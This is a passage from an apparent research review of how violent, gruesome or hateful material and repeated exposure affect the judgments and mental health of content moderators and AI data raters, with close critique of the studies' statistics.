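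Across all the men, the violent film had no significant effect on the number of matches spotted. Men in the sham group spotted fewer matches after the violent film, but only at the middle level of difficulty. Roy and colleagues call this effect robust and suggest that the easiest version was too easy to reveal a difference and the hardest too hard. That explanation may be right, but the effect appeared in only one group of about 26 men, at one of three difficulty levels and on one of two measures.

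The other measure was *d*-prime, which combines correct presses with false alarms to measure how well someone tells matches from non-matches. The film had no significant effect on it, even at the middle level. Roy and colleagues suggest that the stressed men missed more matches but also raised fewer false alarms. They may have become more reluctant to press the key without getting worse at telling the two apart. If pressing the key meant flagging an item, a reviewer affected in the same way would flag fewer items, both those that should be flagged and those that shouldn't.

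In another experiment, described in *Exploring stress response's role in executive function impairments among adults*, Jones showed young adults with difficult childhoods a video of either a school shooting or ordinary classroom activities. The participants repeated strings of digits before and after. Which video they watched didn't predict how well they did, though repeating digits is the kind of simple memory task that stress seems to affect least.

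These experiments are too small to rule out a modest loss of working memory. But they make Giron and de Almeida's result look like an outlier, especially because Qin's and Roy's groups used far more violent footage and tested each person under both conditions.

### The half-second after a disturbing picture

A disturbing picture reliably impairs people's perception for a moment. *Don't look now! Emotion-induced blindness* (Goodhew and Edwards, 2022) reviews experiments in which volunteers watch a stream of photographs at about ten a second. Nearly all the photographs show upright landscapes or streets, but one is turned on its side, and the volunteers have to say which way it is turned. An irrelevant picture, such as a scene of graphic violence or a dull picture of a person, appears shortly before the turned photograph.

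People made more mistakes about a sideways photograph when it came 200 milliseconds after a violent picture than when it came 200 milliseconds after a neutral one. At 800 milliseconds, the difference was gone. Researchers have replicated this many times. Kennedy and Most (2015), in *The Rapid Perceptual Impact of Emotional Distractors*, found that the impairment can begin with the next picture and seems to begin sooner in people prone to negative moods.

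Anything with a strong emotional association seems to take attention away from what follows, so distress may not be the cause. Erotic pictures have the same effect, and so do pictures of birds or cars if the experimenters have already paired them with a blast of noise. *The temporal and perceptual characteristics of emotion-induced blindness* reports the effect even when people could not recall the distracting picture.

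This effect is too brief to matter for most reviewing work, because a rater can reread a line she didn't take in properly. But a moderator skimming a video at several times normal speed would have to stop to look again, and might miss whatever comes just after a gory frame.

Pictures that stay on the screen can distract people for longer. Psychonomic Society's *Watch this … but stay calm* describes an experiment by Esterman and colleagues in which people saw a rapid series of digits on top of background pictures and responded to every digit except 3. *Negative images hijack attention and linger in memory, new study shows* (Dolan, 2025) reports that pictures of distressed people or threatening animals disrupted their attention more than neutral or pleasant pictures did. A reviewer checking a caption beside a photograph of an injury is in a similar position.

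### Listening to someone else's account

Reviewers also rely on what other people tell them about an item, and in an amplification tree most nodes have little other information. After the crash film, each participant in Sharma and colleagues' experiment heard a spoken "summary" of it. Of 18 details from the film, the summary repeated six correctly, got six wrong and left out six. For example, the passenger died of a broken neck, but some participants heard that she had hit the dashboard.

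False information in the summary made people's memory of the film much less accurate. In the first memory test, according to the fitted model, a typical participant was right about 74% of the details that the summary had repeated correctly, 63% of those it had left out and 42% of those it had got wrong. The gap between correctly repeated and misreported details was smaller among people more distressed by the film.

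In that test, the gap shrank because correct reminders helped distressed people less. They were no better at resisting the false details, compared with details the summary had left out, though they did relatively better in a separate test of where they had come across each detail. So a distressed reviewer might get less out of a colleague's accurate note without becoming much more gullible.

This is only a correlation. Everybody watched the crash, and the people who found it most upsetting may differ from the rest in other ways, including how well they remember films. The relationship was also weak, as each extra point of distress went with about 5% lower odds of a right answer on correctly repeated details, relative to the odds on false ones.

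### Which way do gruesome pictures push a verdict?

Experiments with mock jurors are better evidence of which way graphic material skews judgment, because a juror can err only toward conviction or acquittal. Researchers usually give every juror the same evidence about who committed the crime and vary how gruesome the material is. That difference shouldn't change the verdict, even though nobody knows the right verdict in an invented case.

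*Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), a university press release, describes two Australian experiments by David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty. In the first, 68 psychology students read about a man on trial for murdering his estranged wife. In one version the killer stabbed her in the chest. In the other he tortured her for over half an hour and tried to cut off her head. Of the students who read the first version, 13.9% convicted the husband, compared with 34.4% for the second, which works out at 5 of 36 and 11 of 32. These numbers are small, and the versions differ in more than vividness, since students might reasonably take the extra violence as a sign that the killer had a personal grudge.

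The second experiment had 102 students and used photographs from a real murder case. The conviction rate was 41.2% with gruesome photographs, 38.2% with neutral ones and 8.8% with none. The press release's claim that gruesome evidence makes jurors up to five times more likely to convict is based on comparing gruesome photographs with no photographs. Most of the effect came from having photographs at all. If the three groups were equal in size, 14, 13 and 3 students out of 34 voted to convict, so the gruesome and neutral groups differed by one student.

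However, according to the press release, the gruesome photographs made the students angrier at the defendant, and the angrier students found the prosecution's evidence more convincing. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, report that gruesome written descriptions changed neither the students' emotions nor the conviction rate, which conflicts with their own earlier result. This conflict matters for people who rate chatbots, because they mostly judge text.

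A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found that mock jurors convict more often after seeing gruesome photographs than after seeing neutral ones, but the effect is small.

Disgust may matter as much as anger. *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts* (Jacobs) describes a mock murder trial in which gruesome color photographs increased convictions by disgusting the jurors. In ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017), the psychologist Jessica Salerno says that whether emotion informs or biases a verdict is "a complicated question". Bandes and Salerno (2015) argue that the answer depends partly on the decision's purpose.

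The same applies to content review. A rater's disgust is useful evidence when she is deciding whether a photograph of a severed finger is too graphic to show to teenagers. But it is irrelevant to whether a chatbot gave correct first-aid advice about the injury, and it may lead her to mark down good advice.

Emotion can make people harsher toward the victim rather than whoever caused the harm. Dawtry and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined a meta-analysis with new experiments and found that people think worse of innocent victims when the victims' suffering has more emotional impact. The usual explanation is that blaming the victim protects a belief that the world is fair. Photographs can also affect how people divide responsibility in a civil case, according to *Mock juror decision making in a civil negligence trial* (2011). A reviewer who reads a graphic account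 of an assault could become too hard on the attacker or on the person attacked, so an employer would have to test for both.

The jury experiments measure judgment only of the case that contains the gruesome material, so they don't show whether a juror who has seen a mutilated body would be harsher on a shoplifter an hour later. Bean (2020), in *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*, notes that earlier work had not looked at when jurors see the photographs or for how long.

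### Minutes, hours and days

The stress response to a violent film seems to fade within about an hour. In the men Roy and colleagues tested, cortisol was higher after the memory task than before it, but fell below its pre-task level after a further 40-minute break.

Intrusions can continue for several days and might interrupt a rater's work during that time. *Qualitative analysis of hotspots and intrusive memories after viewing an aversive film* notes that they can disrupt concentration in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Whether the milder intrusions of healthy volunteers cause mistakes is unknown, but we can estimate the possible damage. Suppose a rater judges 200 items a day, or 1,000 in a working week, and one of them is as disturbing as a trauma film. Even if all five or six intrusions happen at work and each makes her misjudge an item, she gets about half a percent of the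 week's items wrong because of them.

The estimate changes a lot if she sees such material every day. If every disturbing item causes five or six intrusions and these add up, one item a day would eventually mean five or six intrusions a day, enough to affect almost 3% of her work. Ten items a day would affect more than a quarter of it. Intrusions may well not add up like that, since a person who sees violence every day may react to it less.

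## Does repeated exposure change what people judge to be harmful or true?

Desensitization is a weaker response after repeated exposure, but psychologists use the word for several different changes. A moderator who has watched hundreds of videos of beatings may find that her heart no longer speeds up. She may feel less sorry for the victim. Or her threshold for judging a video harmful may have risen, so that she now leaves up one she would once have removed.

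Only the raised threshold makes her judgments wrong. If the company's rules haven't changed, her answer about the same video shouldn't change either. A steady pulse or a lack of pity may be bad for her, but neither makes her answer wrong. Experiments with colored dots show that the threshold can also shift in people who were never upset. Measuring how numb moderators are therefore can't establish whether they have become lenient.

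### Violent games and films

Much of the research on numbness concerns entertainment. In *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization*, Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007) had people play one of eight violent or nonviolent games for 20 minutes, then measured their bodily response to real violence. The University Record's *Violent media numb viewers to pain of others* reports that such studies found a lower heart rate and less sweating after violent media.

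Bushman and Anderson (2009), in *Comfortably Numb*, went on to study behavior in an experiment that Yong (2009) describes in *Violent films and games delay people from helping others*. In it, 320 students played a violent or nonviolent game for 20 minutes and then began a long questionnaire alone. Three minutes later they heard a recorded fight outside the door, which ended with someone groaning over a twisted ankle. Students who had played a violent game were no less likely to go out and help, but they took 73 seconds on average, compared with 16 for the others. They were also less likely to say they had heard the fight, and those who had heard it rated it as slightly less serious.

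Of these measures, the seriousness rating is closest to what a reviewer does, and it showed only a small difference. The large gap in helping times probably depends on a minority of the students, because only those who helped had a time to measure. According to Yong, 11% of those who preferred fighting games helped, compared with 26% of those who preferred nonviolent ones. If every student fell into one of those groups, between 35 and 83 of the 320 helped.

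In a second experiment, an actor with an injured ankle dropped her crutches outside a cinema. All 162 people observed helped her, but those who had just seen a violent film took 26% longer than those who had just seen a milder one. People entering the two kinds of film behaved alike, so the delay probably wasn't just because violent films attract people who are slower to help. However, the researchers timing them knew which film was showing.

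Tear and Nielsen (2013), in *Failure to Demonstrate That Playing Violent Video Games Diminishes Prosocial Behavior*, found no drop in helping in three experiments. In the first, 64 students played one of four games, and an experimenter later spilled some pens. Eight of the 32 who had played a violent game picked up at least one pen, as did eight of the 32 who hadn't. With so few people, this tie is compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The results also conflict less with Bushman and Anderson's than they appear to, because Bushman and Anderson too had found no difference in whether students helped, and the pen experiments didn't measure how quickly students helped.

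Most such experiments test people immediately after they play, when they may still be keyed up. In *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023) looked for a more lasting change in 89 men with little or no experience of violent games. For two weeks, half of them played a version of *Grand Theft Auto V* with the task of killing as many characters as possible. They killed an average of 2,845 each. The others photographed characters in a version without violence.

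All the men rated how unpleasant they found violent and neutral pictures. They rated the violent ones about 74 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the men who had spent two weeks killing characters in the game reacted just as strongly as those who had taken photographs. The results were 6.6 times as likely if the violent game had not dulled the men's reactions to the pictures as if it had, which is evidence for no effect rather than just a failure to find one. The men's ratings of another person's pain also favored no effect.

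*Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2017) found no significant difference between long-time players of violent games and other people in how their brains responded to others' pain, but it tested only 18 players and 17 others. Lengersdorff and colleagues note that several meta-analyses have found small harmful effects of violent games on empathy and aggression, and that critics attribute these findings to selective reporting and biased analysis. The dispute isn't settled, but the better-controlled evidence gives little reason to expect large effects from a couple of weeks of play. It can't rule out numbness in moderators, who watch real people get hurt and may do so for years.

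### Reading hate speech

Hate speech is closer to what moderators and raters see. For *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) ran two surveys in Poland, with 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. According to International Business Times, they found that people who often come across hate speech are less likely to see it as offensive or abusive. These people were also more prejudiced against the groups it targets.

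This looks like a raised threshold for judging content harmful, but a survey can't show that exposure raised it. Someone who already dislikes refugees may spend time on forums full of abuse and see nothing wrong with the abuse.

The experiment is better evidence of cause. University students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to assess their design and readability, and the researchers varied the pages' content. Soral and colleagues conclude from the three studies that exposure dulls people's sensitivity to hate speech and thereby increases prejudice. Assuming two equal groups of 38, the experiment had less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect smaller than about *d* = 0.64, so its result needs repeating with more people.

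The cover story makes the experiment relevant to AI work because the students read the comments while judging something else, much as a rater might read an abusive conversation to judge whether a chatbot's summary of it is complete. If reading abuse does make the rater more prejudiced, her errors would be uneven. She might become lenient about attacks on refugees but stay strict about attacks on everyone else.

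Members of the same group later used brain scans to study how hate speech affects people's response to the pain of others. According to PsyPost (2023), their paper reports that exposure worsens the ability to understand that pain, but the sample was small, young and politically uniform. The wider literature is also thin. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, found that 19 of the 43 outcomes researchers had studied were covered by only one study each.

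### Seeing the same wrongdoing again

Moderators often see the same viral post many times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) imitated this by texting headlines to 607 Americans over 15 days. The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some came up twice in the study and others as many as 16 times. On day 16, people rated how unethical the behavior was in those headlines and in some new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

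People judged repeated wrongdoings less harshly than new ones, with scores of 79.40 and 80.85. The researchers attributed the difference largely to anger fading as people read about the same act again. More repetitions generally made people more lenient, although an earlier laboratory experiment found no further change between the second reading and the sixth.

A shift of 1.45 points would change about one or two decisions in a hundred if a company removed everything above a fixed score and items were spread evenly along the scale. More decisions would change if many items scored near the cutoff. The study repeated the same stories, so it doesn't show that reading about one company's cruelty to animals makes people more lenient about another's.

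### What happens when harmful items become common?

A threshold can also move when the mix of items changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. When that share then fell to 6% for some students, they started calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half did not change their answers.

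In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category when examples of it become rare. When students judged whether dots were blue, telling them in advance that blue dots would become less common didn't prevent the shift. Asking them to be consistent didn't prevent it either, and if anything made it slightly larger. Offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent students reduced the shift by about 30% on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

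The same thing happened with moral judgments. In the experiment most like content review, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

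When harmful items become more common, the theory predicts the reverse, that people will judge fewer things harmful. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of rising frequency once, in an experiment with 22 students. They raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for some of the students, who became less willing to call a dot blue. They didn't run a rising version with threatening faces or unethical proposals. If the result carries over to harmful material, a rater like Sawyer, who went from seeing extreme material occasionally to seeing it all the time, would come to call fewer things extreme, even if it didn't upset her.

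The theory also implies that when a company sends its worst items to a specialist team, the specialists will grow more lenient and their colleagues stricter, because harmful items become common for the specialists and rare for everyone else. Both groups would still believe they were applying the same policy.

The students who saw a constant mix of proposals were just as likely to reject a borderline one at the end as at the start, even though about 80 of the 240 they read were clearly unethical and some were disgusting. So repeated exposure to unethical proposals didn't by itself make them more lenient within a session. But the proposals were only a sentence or two long, and reading about a disgusting experiment is much milder than watching a killing.

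Other research suggests the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain that people searching for something rare usually miss more of it, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. By that logic, the specialist team would become stricter and everyone else more lenient. Most of those experiments involved visual search, whereas participants classified the dots and proposals one at a time. Rating chatbot replies resembles classification, but looking for one violent moment in an hour of video resembles search, so the two jobs might produce opposite errors.

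It is also hard to say which judgments in the experiments were mistakes, since there is no correct point at which purple becomes blue. But a reviewer with a written policy who treats two equally bad posts differently on Monday and Friday has misapplied the policy at least once, although the policy itself may have changed for good reasons. An annotator interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) pointed out that some of what counts as hate speech now might not have counted ten years ago.

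Over shorter periods, the previous item can affect how a person judges the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found this in three sets of labels from paid online workers. Giving one item a label could make a worker more or less likely to give the next item the same label, and a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. An employer could test for both gradual drift and the effect of the previous item by giving reviewers the same test items early and late in a shift and in different orders. This would directly measure drift in reviewers' thresholds, which neither the game experiments nor the hate speech surveys did.

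### Do moderators come to believe what they moderate?

Repetition affects belief as well as moral judgment. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025.

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether repetition makes claims seem truer to people who review content for a living. They cite reporting by The Verge that some former moderators had come to doubt parts of Holocaust history, or that terrorists carried out the September 11 attacks. These accounts can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the moderators may also have talked to persuasive colleagues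 or looked up the theories at home.

In the first experiment, 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, most of them in India or the Philippines, took a survey during their shift. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and then answered some unrelated questions. Finally, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a rise of 3.2 percentage points after a single earlier viewing.

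Repetition increased the moderators' belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones, so it did not make them noticeably worse at telling the two apart. In a queue with equal numbers of each, extra correct answers on true headlines would roughly offset the extra mistakes on false ones. A misinformation team would probably make more mistakes overall, because most of what it sees repeatedly is likely to be false.

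Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy by asking some people to rate how accurate the first 16 headlines were instead of how interesting they were. In surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, this removed the effect of repetition on belief in false headlines, and may have slightly reversed it.

The accuracy question also worked with a new group of 239 moderators. Among those who first rated interest, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. The accuracy question reduced that effect by 0.15 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28, so the reduction could be tiny or as much as three times the effect of repetition. Another 50 moderators started the survey but didn't finish it, and the researchers don't know which group they were in, although the larger surveys showed no sign that dropouts distorted the result.

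The accuracy question might help because it puts people in a critical frame of mind, which might carry over to other items. It might instead help because people who have already called a headline false remember doing so and give the same answer later, in which case it would protect only the items it was asked about. Lin and colleagues suggest asking moderators about accuracy occasionally, which would work much better if the first explanation is right.

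A moderator checking health claims already has to think about accuracy. People who judge something else, such as whether a post contains nudity or whether a chatbot's tone is polite, may be at greater risk because they read false claims all day and have no reason to assess them. The experiment doesn't measure this risk directly, since it used a survey and not the moderators' real decisions.

### Could a calmer reviewer judge better?

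Desensitization might improve a reviewer's work. Anger seems to make mock jurors readier to convict, so a moderator who no longer gets angry might stick more closely to the rules. Emotional reactions also vary from day to day. One annotator in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* said that on some days, irritated by "how sensitive the whole world is today", they might mark a borderline tweet as not hate speech. Another needed to leave the computer every half hour or so when labeling hate speech, but not during other tasks. If such annotators became less reactive over time, their answers might become steadier.

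The results of Pillai and colleagues suggest what this could cost. As anger faded, people became more lenient, so a calmer reviewer might be more consistent and also consistently too soft. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people judge each item. Suppose reviewers score severity from 0 to 100, and each one's scores are too low by $b$ points on average and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of $s$. If $n$ reviewers judge independently and the company averages their scores, the expected squared error is

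$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Suppose a reactive reviewer's scores are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while a desensitized reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 5 but average 5 points too low. A single desensitized reviewer is more accurate, with an expected squared error of 50 against 100 for a reactive one. If scores are averaged, panels of three are equally accurate. With ten reviewers, the reactive panel is far better, at 10 against 27.5, because averaging can't remove the bias that desensitized reviewers share.

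If the shift were only the 1.45 points that Pillai and colleagues measured, the reactive reviewers would need a panel of 36 to do better, and hardly any company pays that many people to judge one post. A mild loss of anger could therefore be an improvement if it makes people's answers more consistent. The annotator's remark shows that moods can affect labels, but the effect on consistency is still a guess because these studies did not compare new and experienced reviewers' consistency on items with known right answers.

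## How are people who moderate disturbing content for a living affected?

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. They usually have 10 to 30 seconds per decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). At 29 seconds each, a moderator would get through about 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift. Some employers audit the decisions and expect more than 95% to be right. Many moderators have signed secrecy agreements, so they can't tell their families what they saw and may be reluctant to talk to researchers.

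Moderators' exposure to distressing material varies a lot. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 29% of moderators saw something distressing every day, while 44% saw it less than once a month or never. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. About two-thirds reviewed child abuse, and about as many reviewed terrorism. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) cites journalists' estimate that the industry was worth $8 billion in 2024, but it found only a few recent studies of reviewers' well-being and little agreement on what to measure.

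### Why surveys report different rates of distress

Three of the main surveys used the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire on problems such as anxiety, depression and trauma over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40, and higher scores mean more distress.

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and 167 completed the survey. Later papers quote different rates of distress from it because they use different cutoffs. In the survey, 53.0% scored over 11, the cutoff between clinical and non-clinical groups; 47.6% scored 13 or more, which often goes with depression; and 34.6% were in the "moderate-to-severe" range. Distressed moderators may have been more likely to respond, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for moderators in general.

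Spence and DeMarco largely avoided that problem by surveying 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one entertainment company. But the rates in their February 2025 preprint differ from those in the version a journal published in April, although both describe the same 160 people.

| CORE-10 result | 2024 survey | 2025 preprint | 2025 published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% |
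| Score of 13 or more | 47.6% | 46.3% | 33.8% |
| Moderate-to-severe range | 34.6% | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| Correlation with secondary trauma | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Secondary trauma here means symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that come from exposure to traumatic events that happened to other people. Both versions have the same correlation between secondary trauma and general well-being, and the same share of moderators with low well-being. They differ in the results that used the CORE-10.

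The published paper doesn't give a reason for the change, but a correction to how Spence and DeMarco scored the questionnaire would account for it. One reviewer, in the journal's published peer reviews, asked for average scores and reliability figures, and calculating those might have revealed a mistake. The higher correlation also fits this explanation, since two measures of related problems should agree better once both are scored properly. If this is right, 24.4% is the figure to use. The 2024 results are closer to the preprint's, so they may be too high for the same reason, although the people in that survey were also older and had been in the job longer.

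### Moderators in Africa

For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. The moderators' average CORE-10 score was 21.9, compared with 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company, and 55% were in the moderate-to-severe range or above.

The 55% and the 24.4% aren't comparable, because the two papers define the range differently. Abdelkadir and colleagues start the range at a score of about 20 and put a separate "moderate" band below it. Spence and DeMarco sort everyone into healthy, low-to-mild or moderate-to-severe, so their top group must include people with moderate scores. By that wider definition, about 64% of the African moderators still working for TikTok would fall in the range.

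Other differences between the samples exaggerate the gap between the regions. Two-thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day, which was much less common at Spence and DeMarco's company. Also, 83 of the 134 had left the job, while Spence and DeMarco surveyed only current staff. A fairer comparison is between current TikTok moderators in Africa, who averaged 17.2, and moderators at the company who saw distressing content daily. Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure was associated with a score about 4.6 points higher, which implies an average of roughly 14 for that group. This comparison reduces the gap from 11 points to about 3.

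Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1, about half a standard deviation above current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues see this as evidence of long-term trauma, and distress was no lower among people who had left earlier. But the survey compared different people at one point in time, and some may have left because they were already distressed. Losing an income could also explain part of the difference, since former moderators with another job scored 4.1 points lower than those without one.

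Researchers disagree even on what score is normal. Spence and DeMarco cite a general-population average of 4.7, which is less than half their company's average. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9, which is close to the company's average. The African moderators' average is at least double either figure.

### What clinical interviews add

Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 international moderators with questionnaires, which can only suggest that someone has a disorder. They then added clinical interviews and a comparison group in a smaller American study.

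In the international survey, 25.9% of moderators scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression. The paper's higher PTSD figure, 47.8%, covers only the 90 moderators who reported a trauma that could qualify for the diagnosis.

These moderators reported an average of 13 work-related intrusions over the previous two weeks, or about one a day. Volunteers who watch a single trauma film have about five or six in the following week, only slightly fewer than moderators who see such material for hours every day, so the number of intrusions evidently doesn't rise with every disturbing item. Even if every intrusion caused a mistake, the average moderator would make about one extra mistake a day, though some moderators reported far more intrusions.

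The American study compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support. The groups had similar pay, hours and education, but people in the comparison group didn't expect to see distressing material. Trained interviewers assessed everyone at the start and tried to assess them again three months later.

| Finding at the start | Moderators (19) | Comparison workers (26) |
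|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 | 4 |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 | 8 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | 11 | 7 |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, by questionnaire | 17 | 13 |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 | 10 |

The questionnaire suggested PTSD in five moderators, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. These numbers are tiny, but they are a good reason not to treat the survey rates as rates of illness.

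The paper's most striking result is that interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations higher than comparison workers', but this difference comes largely from who got a rating. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Viewing disturbing material at work can qualify, so all 19 moderators got a rating, but only one comparison worker did. That person scored 1 out of 80, and the other 25 apparently counted as zero, which matches the group's reported average of 0.04. On the questionnaire, about two-thirds of the comparison workers reported some kind of trauma, and the two groups' PTSD scores did not differ significantly.

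The paper also reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, based on three cases among moderators and none among the other participants. If those three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. The difference was no longer significant at the three-month follow-up. With groups this small, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could also easily have missed a real harm.

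Gauthier and colleagues say their research doesn't show that moderation causes mental health problems. They didn't assess anyone before the job began, and some of the 11 moderators with past depression may have had it before they started moderating. The comparison workers drank more heavily than the moderators, which suggests that their jobs or backgrounds had problems too. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

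Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" were the strongest predictor of distress, both at the start and three months later. This is weak evidence about what causes the distress, because such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression, and people who are depressed now are more likely to be depressed in three months.

### Does having to decide make viewing worse?

Moderators have to think about what an image means to judge it, which might strengthen their memory of it. Researchers at Flinders University tested this in three experiments, reported in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026). They randomly assigned people to do different tasks while they viewed negative images, then measured intrusions, anxiety and mood.

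In the first experiment, 222 people judged either what the images showed or how they were composed. Those who judged the content had fewer intrusions and found them less unwanted and less intense. A second experiment, with 225 people, found no difference between the same two tasks. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or just looked. Mood worsened more among those who just looked, but the two groups did not otherwise differ.

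This is weak evidence that judging protects people, because the two benefits appeared on different measures and the first didn't replicate. It is better evidence that judging does no great harm. If the groups were equal in size, each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.38, so a small harm remains possible. The participants also didn't face the months of exposure or the threat of a bad performance review that moderators do. The result is mildly reassuring for AI oversight, because overseers have to judge what they see.

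### Pay, quotas and who stays in the job

All three CORE-10 surveys found more distress among moderators who saw distressing content more often. In the African survey, each step up a seven-point exposure scale was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or about 5.4 points between the bottom and the top. But the same people reported both, and distressed moderators may remember more of the day's material as upsetting. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and daily hours of exposure, perhaps because few of their moderators spent more than about four hours a day on such material.

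The working conditions that African moderators described would be stressful even for someone who reviewed only spam. Some had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the job was only when training began. Employers had moved many of them to another country and then let their work permits expire, so one man was frightened whenever he saw a police officer. Pay barely covered the rent. Managers tracked what share of their time moderators spent using the system, and one moderator described refreshing an empty queue to keep his numbers up.

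Abdelkadir and colleagues argue that such conditions are driving the crisis. They may be right, but their statistical model of distress didn't include pay, permits, quotas or earlier trauma, so their argument depends mainly on written survey answers and interviews. They recruited through moderators' online groups, with help from union groups, and chose interviewees partly for how detailed their survey answers were, so people with the worst experiences may have been more likely to take part.

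Moderators elsewhere also complain about targets. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 people who had reviewed child abuse material. Many said that quotas for speed and accuracy added to the stress of the material, especially under managers who didn't understand what the work was like. One moderator noticed that more people quit teams handling the worst content than teams handling bullying or election misinformation, which suggests that the content matters too.

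In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. The paper concludes that good working conditions protect moderators. However, distress could cause guilt about breaks, and adjusting for that guilt can then hide the effect of exposure on distress. A better test would be whether exposure does less harm to moderators with supportive colleagues than to those without.

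Moderation isn't always worse for well-being than other jobs. Of the moderators Spence and DeMarco studied, 89 had moved from customer support, and half of those said their well-being had improved. This may not hold elsewhere, because the company offers its moderators tailored support and many of them rarely see anything distressing.

Who takes the job and who stays also affect the results. The 2023 interviews suggest that newcomers either learn to shut down emotionally in the first few months or leave. If so, a survey of current staff would miss many of the people the work hurt most. On the other hand, people with earlier trauma may already have symptoms when they start. One African moderator complained that recruiters did not explain the work or check whether applicants had a history that it might aggravate.

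To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow people from before their first shift, or compare coworkers randomly assigned to review either violent videos or spam. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators for 18 months, but they were taking part in a psychological health program during that time. On present evidence, disturbing content probably adds to moderators' distress, but it is unclear by how much.

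### Nobody measured accuracy

None of these surveys, interview studies or experiments measured how accurately people judged content. A few comments in the 2023 interviews suggest that moderators might do their work less well. One moderator said that when she started she was often off sick and could barely stay awake at work, and another took two or three days off after seeing something he couldn't get out of his head. But tiredness and absence don't show that moderators made wrong decisions, and many of those interviewed had learned to view the material analytically.

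The quotas may affect moderators' accuracy as much as their health. Doroc and colleagues' results suggest that stress harms decisions mainly under time pressure. If so, a moderator with 10 to 30 seconds per item might do worse than an equally distressed laboratory volunteer with no time limit.

An accuracy target of 95% might not reveal the problem. It allows 50 mistakes in a shift of 1,000 items, so a moderator whose accuracy fell from 98% to 96% would make twice as many mistakes and still pass. If employers dismissed everyone who fell below the target, the remaining staff would look accurate however badly distress had affected those dismissed.

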